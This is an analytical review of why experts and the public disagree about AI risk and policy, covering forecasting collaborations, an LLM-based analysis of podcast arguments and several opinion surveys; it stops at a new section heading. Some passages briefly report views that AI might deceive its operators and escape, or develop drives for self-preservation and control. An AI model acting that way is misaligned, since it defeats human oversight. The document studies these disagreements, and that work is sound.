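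The two sides agree about much of what would follow from strong AGI, their name for AI that matches top humans. Both expect AI to behave broadly like a normal technology until it gets close to that point. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all. The two sides disagree about whether that will happen. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to need long experience in the real world, which engineering in the lab cannot replace.

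The institute found almost the reverse. Its two groups gave nearly the same chance of powerful AI by 2100 but disagreed about whether it would be deadly. Disagreements about AI forecasts therefore include at least two different disputes. Better evidence about when powerful AI will arrive would help settle the one in Asterisk, but would do much less to settle the one between the institute's groups.

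Some of the disagreement also comes from the definition of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a property of a system together with its environment, so a model still in the lab can't have it. If someone announces AGI after a model passes a set of tests, the two groups could agree on every score but disagree about whether the model is AGI. They could avoid that dispute by asking which jobs the model can do in ordinary workplaces.

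Both groups thought AI systems might match or beat the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. But none of the authors would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that high benchmark scores are weak evidence that AI can do the job a benchmark is supposed to represent. Even a superhuman score on SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing problems in real software, wouldn't mean that a model could start replacing software engineers, they argued. The *AI 2027* forecasters agree that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but disagree about its size, and they treat some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

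Both groups also expected early 2029 to look much like 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI still unable to discover new science independently. The *AI 2027* authors only barely agreed, because they considered strong AGI in 2027 plausible, though earlier than their median forecasts.

Both groups made these forecasts, so we won't learn which group is right about the longer run if they come true. The authors said they were still working together on measurements that would distinguish between the two futures they predict before one of them arrives. Those measurements would be more useful to the debate than another benchmark that both groups expect AI to beat.

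Besides the audits and transparency rules mentioned earlier, both groups want legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems for safety. They think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, partly because defenders need practice with the technology. They also think a rapid jump in AI capabilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret, so governments should watch for one.

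Both groups consider these measures sensible in any future they can foresee. Their agreement is therefore more stable than the one between Iris and Paul, who both supported a centralized project but expected it to have opposite effects. The *AI 2027* team could adopt Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts and still support audits.

The two groups agree less about alignment. Both say the problem is unsolved, want more research on it, and would treat every current AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor think other methods of control can manage much of the danger. The *AI 2027* authors expect those methods to fail once AI becomes much more capable than people, so they consider solving alignment essential. This difference can go unnoticed while there is money for both kinds of research, but it would probably surface if a government could fund only one. Because the two groups set out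 to find what they had in common, readers can't tell from a list of shared policies how much they disagree about the rest.

In a RAND paper, Predd and colleagues describe polarized debates about AGI strategy and try to move them forward by naming two things humanity needs to benefit from AI. The first is a way of living alongside AI in which people keep meaningful control over their lives. The second is enough stability among rival powers to give people time to develop that way of living. According to Fudan University's account, they also argue that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding futures that take away their capacity for self-determination.

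People who fear AI takeover and people who fear dictatorship could both accept the goal of protecting self-determination, since either outcome would leave most of humanity with no say in its future. But two governments may agree to protect "self-determination" while one means the freedom of its citizens and the other means the freedom of the state. Even people who agree on the meaning would have to predict whether one AI project or several competing ones would be more likely to preserve self-determination.

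## An analysis of the arguments speakers give

The people in those collaborations had agreed to question their opponents. Few people in AI policy ever do this, but many have explained their views at length in public. Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, three scholars of organizations, used language models to analyze such explanations from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests typically talk for two or three hours. They published the first version of *Why They Disagree* in December 2025 and a revised version, with more interviews, in September 2026. The revised version covers episodes 1 to 493, except two that were unavailable.

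Koçak and Puranam had already argued for diagnosing a conflict before trying to resolve it. In *Decoding cultural conflicts* (2023), written with Afşar Yegin, they described conflicts that arise, even when incentives are aligned, because people interpret or evaluate the same information differently.

### From an interview to a root disagreement

Each argument in the study has a conclusion and some premises, usually between four and seven. Every premise gets one of five types.

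| Premise type | What it does | Example from the podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Claims that something is or was the case | Even countries avoid bioweapons, partly because they can't protect their own people |
| Forecast | Predicts something without giving a cause | AI will make many jobs go away |
| Causal | Claims that one thing produces, prevents or changes another | Automation produces wealth gaps |
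| Definitional | Sets what a term covers | True connection requires being deeply seen and understood |
| Evaluative | Calls something good, bad or desirable | Real human interaction is preferable |

A conditional forecast such as "releasing the weights will make an attack more likely" would count here as a causal premise because it names a cause.

Two models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, separately summarized what each guest said about AI and extracted the arguments. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then compared the results and chose one version or combined them. People leave out premises they consider obvious, so the models also added whatever premises were needed to get from the stated ones to the conclusion, on the assumption that the speaker was consistent. For example, the podcaster Andrew Huberman said that AI personas are filling dating platforms and that he prefers real human interaction.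 He concluded that the spread of AI personas is concerning. The models added the premise that replacing human interaction with AI in dating is undesirable.

This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, which the models sorted by topic and labeled optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. For existential risk, they compared each of the 87 optimistic conclusions with each of the 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out 40 pairs in which both came from the same person. For each of the remaining 9,182 pairs, they checked whether one speaker could consistently hold both conclusions. Excluding the pairs that passed this test left 7,526 disagreements.

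The models then identified the premises on which each pair disagreed. They classified a disagreement as derivative if settling one of the pair's other disagreements would make it disappear, and as a root otherwise. A pair can have several roots. The models found no conflicting premises in 49 pairs, so the results cover the remaining 7,477.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks fears of extinction are overblown, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI. LeCun expects such AI to arrive gradually. He says engineers will first build systems about as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they go, much as they made turbojets safer over decades. If some AI systems go rogue, he thinks people can use good ones against them. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He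 says such control would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug, even as it rewrites itself, and that a fatal mistake would leave no second chance.

The models found seven collisions and called three of them roots:

- **Forecast:** whether AI will advance gradually enough to manage, or keep modifying itself beyond anyone's control
- **Causal:** whether good AI systems can stop rogue ones before the damage is irreversible
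- **Factual:** whether the historical pattern of countermeasures following breakthroughs applies to a risk that allows no second chance

Koçak, Puranam and Truong trace the other four disagreements, including those over guardrails and over whether turbojets or perpetual motion is the better analogy, to differing forecasts. They conclude that the two men do not disagree about values, since both treat extinction as unacceptable, and that their dispute comes down to three questions researchers could study.

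This account is probably too simple. Even if Yampolskiy accepted that superintelligence will arrive gradually, he could still think that nobody can guarantee the behavior of software that rewrites itself, so the disagreement over guardrails would remain. The causal and factual disagreements also both depend on his premise that there is no second chance, so they may be one disagreement counted twice.

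LeCun's conclusion that the risks are manageable also doesn't directly contradict Yampolskiy's conclusion that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Turbojets, for example, are manageable, though nobody guarantees that one will never fail. The two men could agree on the chance of failure and still disagree about whether it is low enough, which depends partly on how bad a failure would be. Their causal disagreements may therefore obscure a disagreement about acceptable risk.

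### What divides speakers on existential risk

Speakers use some types of premise much more than others, so those types will conflict more often by chance alone. LeCun and Yampolskiy have 23 premises between them, of which 12 are factual, seven causal, three forecasts and one definitional. If conflicts involved premises at random, about half would be factual, but only one of the three roots of their disagreement is. Koçak, Puranam and Truong made this comparison for every pair of speakers and averaged the results.

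| Premise type | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.7% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Causal premises and forecasts account for much more of the root disagreement than their numbers would predict, and factual premises for much less. Values also account for less, by about five percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.7 to 7.9. The interval allows for the fact that the same 193 conclusions appear in thousands of pairs. Taken together, causal, forecast and factual roots make up about 85 percent of the total, which is the best direct evidence so far that people disagree about existential risk mainly because they expect different things to happen. (The adversarial collaboration between skeptics and concerned forecasters, which the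 three researchers cite in support, did not measure values.)

The percentages give every disagreement equal weight. A pair with three causal roots and one evaluative root is recorded as 25 percent evaluative, even if only the evaluative one keeps the speakers on opposite sides. Ana would have changed her mind about the release if she had adopted only Ben's badness weights, but a count of their disagreements could not show this.

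The share of root disagreements that concern values also depends heavily on the test for roots. Values made up 16.1 percent of all the collisions, almost exactly their share of the premises, and fell to 11.1 percent after the models set aside the derivative collisions. The models often classified a disagreement about values as the result of another disagreement. That is plausible when two people disagree about how urgent a danger is because they disagree about how near it is. But as with LeCun and Yampolskiy, nobody asked the speakers whether settling the supposed root would settle the rest.

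### Jobs and artificial companions

Koçak, Puranam and Truong ran the same analysis on arguments about employment and on arguments about AI's effects on human relationships, many of which concern artificial companions.

| Premise type | Jobs: premises | Jobs: roots | Companionship: premises | Companionship: roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 29.0% | 37.8% | 24.0% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 18.9% | 47.8% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
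| Factual | 33.8% | 7.5% | 34.2% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 15.8% | 6.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitional | 2.5% | 0.2% | 4.1% | 10.4% |

Nearly half of the root disagreements about jobs are over forecasts. The economist Paul Krugman and the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee, for example, disagree about whether software is already displacing many workers and whether it soon will. Researchers can answer the first question by measuring current displacement, and the second will become easier to answer with time.

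Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio are harder to reconcile. Both expect automation to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread and new jobs will appear without government help, which is a causal question. They also disagree about whether a change that benefits people on average calls for emergency measures when it harms many of them. The models classified two of the four roots of their disagreement as causal and two as evaluative.

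In the companionship debate, the largest category of roots is still causal, but almost 30 percent are evaluative and about 10 percent definitional, compared with 11 and 4 percent for existential risk. But guests also use more evaluative premises overall when they discuss companionship. Relative to that higher baseline, evaluative premises are overrepresented among the roots by only 4 points (confidence interval −8.8 to 17.2). Definitional premises are overrepresented by 6.4 points (−1.1 to 16.7). Neither difference is statistically significant, which isn't surprising with only 34 optimistic and 25 pessimistic conclusions.

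The example chosen to show a clash of values isn't very good. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot company Replika, reported that 80 percent of conversations with it make users feel better immediately, and she concluded that such systems can reduce loneliness. The models paired this with Huberman's concern about AI in human relationships and classified every conflict between them as evaluative. But someone could easily believe that a chatbot helps lonely people and also worry about dating apps filling up with AI personas, so by the study's own test this may not be a disagreement at all.

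### Who checked the labels

Two doctoral students tested how well the models extracted arguments from 30 summaries. They first extracted the arguments themselves, then checked the models' versions for mistakes, fabrications and omissions. In November 2025, at least one student had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. By June 2026, after the researchers had revised the system, both students fully accepted 196 of 200 arguments from the same summaries. That is a good result, though approving an argument is easier than producing the same one independently.

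The students reviewed the arguments, but not the type of each disagreement or which disagreements were roots. For those steps, the appendix reports how often the models agreed. On existential risk, when the models found the same conflict, they assigned it the same type 84.6 percent of the time. Both of the models that did the initial work matched the final verdict on whether a disagreement was a root in 72.5 percent of cases. Out of 21,524 labels, the researchers themselves resolved 31 that didn't fit the scheme.

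Models can agree because they make the same mistake, so the natural check on the new results would be to have people label a sample of the podcast disagreements and compare their labels with the models'. *LLMs as mediators* (Koçak et al., 2024) made a similar comparison. It tested whether language models can tell causal disagreements from evaluative ones, and found that GPT-3.5 did worse than either GPT-4 or people.

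Some labels look wrong. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said that machines designed to capture human intimacy are psychological and social weapons of mass destruction, and the models labeled this a factual premise. They then paired it with Mark Zuckerberg's vision of AI systems as realistic team members and recorded a factual disagreement. But "weapon of mass destruction" is as much a condemnation of these machines as a description, like "cruel" in Putnam's example.

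Disputes over evidence are also hard to classify as factual or evaluative. The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses arguments for existential risk as untestable, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, describes a specific way an AI system could deceive its operators and escape. The models classified this disagreement about testability as factual. But when the researchers resolved the stray labels, they classified disputes over whether evidence gives valid grounds for belief as evaluative. They acknowledge that their scheme does not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as a good reason.

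If a tenth of the existential-risk roots now assigned to other types were really evaluative, the evaluative share would rise from 11 to about 20 percent. That would still be a small part of the total, but it would no longer be below the present baseline of 16.6 percent. The finding that causal claims and forecasts predominate is therefore fairly secure, but the finding that disagreements over values are unusually rare is much less so.

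### Values that nobody states

Speakers leave evaluative premises unstated 42.5 percent of the time, more often than any other type of premise. For example, a guest who explains how AI might kill everyone rarely adds that this would be bad. An analysis of what people say could therefore miss values that affect their conclusions.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong's method partly answers this objection, because it uses models to infer missing premises and includes them in the comparison. The researchers also note that the method identified the clash of values between Altman and Dalio instead of forcing it into the usual pattern. If missing values fully explained the low evaluative share, the evaluative premises that the models did find should still have conflicted about as often as other premises, but on existential risk they were less often at the root of a disagreement.

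But an inferred premise is only the minimum needed to complete an argument. From Harari's warning, the models inferred that destroying the foundations of human society would be catastrophically undesirable, which hardly anyone would dispute. Completing the argument didn't require inferring how undesirable this would be compared with extinction. Ana and Ben would both say that concentration of power is bad, and the method would record agreement, though Ben considers it four times as bad as Ana does. The models were also instructed not to count differences of emphasis as disagreements, and a difference in badness weights can sound like a difference of emphasis.

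The models found no evaluative premises, stated or inferred, in LeCun's or Yampolskiy's arguments. Both men may well consider extinction unacceptable, but the extracted arguments don't show how much risk of it each would accept for the benefits of AI.

### From one podcast to policy

One host chose all the speakers. In the smaller set of episodes that the first version covered, academics and technology executives made up more than 60 percent of those who discussed AI risk, men made up about 88 percent, and few guests came from government. People who build or study technology may explain their views in terms of mechanisms, while a bishop or a trade unionist might explain theirs differently. The guests also spoke at different times, with Dalio in episode 54 and Altman in episode 367, so some apparent disagreements about the facts may only mean that the facts had changed.

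Most of the conclusions are about how large or likely a danger is. A speaker can be optimistic about existential risk and still worry seriously about AI. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher, said that current risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from AI being too capable. The models labeled this one conclusion both optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about AI safety and reliability. His position on a pause or on open weights is unclear from this conclusion.

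The same problem arises with concentration of power. Seven speakers argued that powerful AI in a few hands could enable authoritarian control, and the models grouped them with the pessimists on existential risk. The models grouped eight others with the optimists for arguing that the danger comes from human misuse rather than from AI acting on its own. Someone worried mainly about a dictator with AI could fit into either group. One of the student reviewers also noticed that the models had taken a separate conclusion by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, about AI driving inequality and concentrating power, and made it a premise for his view that debates about alignment are a distraction. The reviewer found this reasonable, but someone studying concentration of power would want to keep the conclusion separate.

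Few arguments in the existential-risk debate are about specific policies. One speaker argued that open source and competition keep AI developers close enough in capability that none can dominate. Another argued that open-sourcing advanced AI releases it before anyone has made it safe, and a third argued that survival requires shutting down large computing clusters. Three arguments are too few to show why people disagree about open weights or a pause.

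The podcast contains more about policy than the study has analyzed so far. The models assigned 157 conclusions to regulation and governance and 138 to concentration of power, compared with 120 to employment. Pairing the 38 optimistic and 65 pessimistic conclusions about regulation would produce 2,470 pairs, slightly more than for employment. But an optimist about regulation might believe either that new rules will work or that they are unnecessary, so the comparison would have to sort speakers by what they want governments to do.

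A study aimed at policy would need arguments for and against the same proposal, such as a rule against releasing the weights of models above some level of capability. Public consultations are an obvious source, because every respondent answers the same question. Researchers have begun building tools to analyze the responses. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) contains French citizens' contributions to public consultations, with the arguments marked up partly by hand and partly by machine. It also describes other collections, including 2,600 opinions from debates on the European Green Deal and five German consultations on transport. *Traceable by Design* (2026) presents a language-model system for analyzing responses to EU regulatory consultations. Such tools could extract the arguments, and the five premise types could help explain why respondents disagree.

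In 2024, *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* noted that ministers, more than researchers, had promoted using language models to summarize consultations, and that researchers had published few results. It also described a project in which people set priorities for AI policy on Polis, a platform where users write short statements and anonymously mark which ones by other people they support. Polis records what people favor but not necessarily why, so Iris and Paul would look like allies there.

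Consultations have their own biases. Companies and campaign groups write to persuade, and a regulator that asks for evidence will mostly receive factual and causal claims, even from people who would oppose the rule whatever the evidence showed. Researchers could go back to a sample of respondents, show each one an opponent's root premise, and ask, "If you came to believe this, would you still want the same rule?" They could then ask the same question about the opponent's values.

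## Surveys of forecasts, values and policy views

In 1953 Friedman claimed that people disagree about economic policy mainly because they predict different consequences. In 1998 the economists Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba published *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, a survey that could test this claim. They questioned labor economists and public economists, who study taxes and government spending, at 40 leading American research universities.

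The economists said which policy proposals they favored and answered questions about values, such as how much income the government should redistribute and how to weigh efficiency against equality. They also gave best estimates and 95 percent confidence intervals for quantities relevant to the proposals. One was the effect of a higher minimum wage on teenage employment, which is close to the forecast in Friedman's example.

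The experts' policy positions were more closely related to their values than to their estimates or party identification. Their estimates varied widely, more than their stated ranges would suggest, so agreement about the facts doesn't explain this result. Most surveys about AI leave out questions about values. If Fuchs and his colleagues had done the same, they would have found experts who disagreed about both the facts and policy, and it would have been natural to conclude that one disagreement explained the other.

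The result doesn't refute Friedman completely. An estimate of one quantity covers only one of a policy's effects, so it may predict someone's position poorly even if their position depends entirely on forecasts. The values questions also resembled some of the policy questions. Someone who says the government should redistribute more income has already partly answered a question about a redistributive tax. And economists rarely disagree about a quantity as much as forecasters disagree about AI, where one person's probability of catastrophe can be hundreds of times another's. Forecasts may matter more in disputes over AI than they did among the economists, but testing this requires measuring values as well.

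### How much the wording moves the forecasts

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Three groups of respondents each received a different version of a question about catastrophe.

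The basic version of the question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of disempowerment. A second version added a limit of 100 years, and a third asked how likely it was that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The median answer was 5 percent for the first two and 10 percent for the third. Answers to the third should have been lower, because losing control of AI is only one way for AI advances to cause extinction. For example, a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen would count under the basic version but probably not under the third. The answers were probably higher because naming a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

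In a fourth question, researchers divided 100 percent among possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with extinction as the example of the worst category. Thirty-eight percent gave that category at least a 10 percent chance, compared with 51 percent on the question about control. This question also mixes forecasts with values, because each researcher had to decide which outcomes besides extinction counted as extremely bad.

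AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports a survey from December 2024. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives figures from a survey of that date, probably the same one. A quarter of the respondents put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1 percent or less, the median was 10 percent, and a quarter said 25 percent or more. One of the 2023 wordings had also produced a median of 10 percent, so any claim that the median doubled since 2023 needs to rest on answers to the same question.

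The wording therefore matters a lot for trends and headlines but much less for explaining why researchers disagree. Changing the question at most doubled the median, while the 75th-percentile probability in 2024 was 25 times the 25th-percentile probability.

Forecast dates are more sensitive to how a question is framed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of strong framing effects in expert surveys. In 2023, the median forecast put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not put a 50% chance on all occupations becoming fully automatable until 2116. The second milestone should follow soon after the first unless something other than ability delays it, and 69 years would be a long delay.

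Survey estimates can also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used a question adapted from AI Impacts' basic version. Before the event began, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which may explain some of the gap. But the gap can't be attributed to the audience alone, because its question also included a qualification about AI development continuing "unimpeded", offered ranges to choose from, and was asked more than two years later.

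These medians leave out people who decline to answer. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control by 2050, three mathematics professors gave figures between 60 and 80 percent and others thought it was low. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that a third group said nobody knows enough to make an estimate. People in that group may still have firm opinions about a pause.

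The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the collaboration between skeptics and concerned forecasters, avoids some of these problems with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel's experts answer specific questions repeatedly, and the institute scores their answers as outcomes become known. The median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. In the spring of 2026, the institute also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek. Like the institute's earlier definitions, this one excludes a bloodless dictatorship.

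The panel is useful for checking forecasts of the early steps toward a catastrophe. It would be more useful for understanding the policy disputes if the institute asked the same experts to estimate each probability with and without a given policy, rate how bad the outcome would be, and say whether they supported the policy.

### Similar fears and different policies

In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity's future. They broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority. More safety research can appeal to people with very different estimates of the risk.

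Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and the concerns raised most often were concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view. The researchers still disagreed about how to govern it, and some explained why a proposed remedy might be worse than the problem. A survey that asked only how worried they were would have missed this disagreement over whether an intervention would help or do harm.

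An October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers seems to show a similar pattern. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 64 percent found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while just under 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. So at least a fifth considered the risk plausible without asking for a slowdown. They might think that a slowdown would fail, that its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits, or that the risk is plausible but not likely. The survey was small, and its sample may not be typical of the field.

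A larger survey came closer to the economists' design, though on a different subject. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. Respondents were asked to forecast whether AI systems will ever feel or perceive anything, and to give their moral views about such systems and their opinions on policy.

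| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Median chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Developers should never build such systems | 17% agree | 41% agree |
| Governments should regulate them now | 41% agree | 66% agree |
| They would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 46% agree | 59% agree |

Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' median forecasts of when such systems will arrive, but the public was more than twice as likely to say that nobody should build them. The groups therefore seem to have different values.

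The last row of the table suggests another explanation. More of the public expected these systems to be dangerous, which is also a forecast. People who agree about when a technology will arrive may still disagree about what it will do, so a survey has to cover the forecasts that matter to the policy before anyone can attribute the remaining disagreement to values. It would also have to compare individuals, as the economists' survey did, because two groups can have the same median while their members hold different combinations of views.

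### Experts who see a tool and experts who see an agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. People in one cluster tended to agree that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated. Those in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted AI researchers to worry about catastrophe.

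These are mostly disagreements about how AI will behave, and they go together with views on when to build AGI, which is close to a policy question. Field asked respondents when we should build AGI, defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn AI off, while those who thought AGI should never be built gave it 1.8.

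The groups also differed by occupation, as these average ratings show.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Some AI systems may have welfare we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

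The safety researchers' column appears to describe only seven people, since every average in it is a multiple of one seventh. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program, and only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part. The survey is better evidence that these beliefs go together than of how common they are.

The clusters divide people less neatly than their names suggest. Of all respondents, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 percent agreed with both. Someone could reasonably hold both views if, for example, they thought the risk was 2 percent but often heard it put at 50 percent.

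Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew least about AI safety theory. Across the whole sample, 63 percent had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. He suggests that better communication about AI safety should start by explaining such concepts.

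That could help, but the survey doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worried. People who are already worried have more reason to read about alignment, and some go on to work on it. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts, so each side could cite the survey as evidence that the other is uninformed.

Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of three warnings about technology or a mainstream news article, and recorded their beliefs before and afterward. Random assignment is the right way to test whether an argument changes beliefs. To learn whether the new beliefs change policy views, a researcher would also have to ask, before and after the reading, about a particular policy, such as a rule against releasing the weights of the most capable models.

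### Public support for slowing or banning AI

In a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent at about the right speed and 8 percent too slowly. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about three quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

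According to Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ*, 86 percent of Democrats and 82 percent of Republicans considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. They differed much more on competing with other countries, which 63 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats considered highly important. So the gap over speed might come less from how much each party fears losing control of AI than from how much harm each expects from a slowdown.

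But "important" doesn't separate values from forecasts. A Republican might give competition a high rating because he cares more about American power, or because he thinks China is closer to catching up. Thinking that AI is moving too fast is also different from supporting a law to slow it. (Even a poll about slowing AI isn't a poll about stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summed up its own findings in September 2026 as support for the first and not the second.)

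In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) examined what correlates with support for such policies, using a survey of 1,099 American adults designed to match the population and conducted from May to July 2023. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 4.79 for slowing AI development and 4.71 for a set of bans on smarter-than-human AI, on data centers big enough to train it, and on sentient AI.

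Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk by averaging respondents' ratings of four claims: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations. They estimated how support for each policy varied with perceived risk and with trust, holding the other factors and demographic characteristics constant. A coefficient of 0.5 in the table means that respondents one standard deviation higher on that factor were, on average, half a standard deviation higher in support.

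| | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was by far the best predictor. Two people who differed by 1.6 points in perceived risk but were alike on the other measures would differ by about three quarters of a point on slowing AI and almost a full point on the bans. Adding perceived risk to the model raised the share of variation it accounted for from 28 to 46 percent for slowing AI and from 20 to 46 percent for the bans.

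This is the best evidence among these surveys that people who consider AI more dangerous want stronger restrictions. It doesn't show that forecasts matter more than values, because the survey had no comparable measure of values. More than half of the variation in support remained unexplained, and values could account for much of that. The word "harmful" is also vague. Respondents might agree that AI may harm future generations because they expect a disaster, or because they think a life spent talking to chatbots is a bad one.

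On average, respondents were slightly below the midpoint on whether AI is likely to cause extinction, at 3.86, but above it on every ban. People can evidently support strong measures against a catastrophe without thinking it likely. That makes sense if they consider it extremely bad, or if other harms worry them more.

Some of the trust questions are also about forecasts. Bullock and colleagues measured trust in government partly by asking whether governments have the power to enforce regulations on AI development. Someone who says no may be very frightened of AI and still see no point in a law to slow it. The answer is close to a conditional forecast, which most surveys of AI risk omit. People with more trust in government were more supportive of both policies.

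### Why the correlation doesn't settle the cause

Bullock and colleagues say they couldn't test causes with their data. The obvious explanation for the correlation is that people judge how dangerous AI is and then choose a policy, but several other explanations would produce the same result.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told a reporter covering the September 2026 poll that his main concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own. He pictured driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*. If someone with both worries supports a slowdown, a pollster can't tell whether he would still want it if his job were safe. Wanting a slowdown to protect his job might make him find stories about killer robots more convincing. Or distrust of technology companies might make a person both expect harm and want rules, without either opinion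 causing the other.

Expected policies can also affect forecasts. A reader commenting on Hanania's article pointed out that some people may predict a low risk of catastrophe because they expect governments to regulate AI or even ban it. Such a person would appear in the data as an optimist who supports strict rules, but her optimism would not be evidence that the rules are unnecessary, because it depends on governments adopting them.

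Research on climate change offers good evidence that people's factual beliefs can follow their values. In a 2012 study in Nature Climate Change, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues measured the scientific knowledge and numerical skill of 1,540 American adults, then asked them how serious a risk climate change poses. If people dismissed the risk because they didn't understand the science, those who scored higher should have been more worried and closer to agreement with one another.

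Disagreement about climate change was greater among people with more scientific literacy and numeracy. Concern rose with these skills among people with egalitarian and communal values, and fell among those who favored hierarchy and individualism. Kahan and his colleagues argued that a person's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate, but can lose them the respect of friends and coworkers. It is therefore rational, in a narrow sense, for people to use their intelligence to defend their group's view.

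The study also surveyed people at only one time, so it can't prove that explanation. More knowledgeable people may simply know which sources their side trusts and follow them more closely. Either way, if someone's forecast depends on their group, it isn't independent of their values, even if they sincerely describe the dispute as factual. Better evidence may then have less effect than a swap calculation suggests.

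An AI version of the test would have to check whether people with different values move further apart as they learn more about AI. Field found a link between familiarity and concern, and Bullock and colleagues found that education made no difference to policy support, but neither finding shows whether this happens. If knowledge made one side more worried and the other less, the two effects could cancel out and education would appear irrelevant.

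AI also wasn't yet a partisan issue in the way that climate change was. In the 2023 data, political orientation had no detectable relationship with support for slowing AI. Conservatives were slightly more supportive of bans, but that difference disappeared once Bullock and colleagues took trust and perceived risk into account. By September 2026, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say that AI was moving too fast, and President Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown. The two surveys used different questions, so part of the change may come from the wording. But Republicans may also have followed Trump's lead, or become less worried independently of him. Pollsters could distinguish these explanations by interviewing the same people before and after a party leader takes a position, and checking whether their forecasts of danger change along with their policy views.

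## What divides people over open weights

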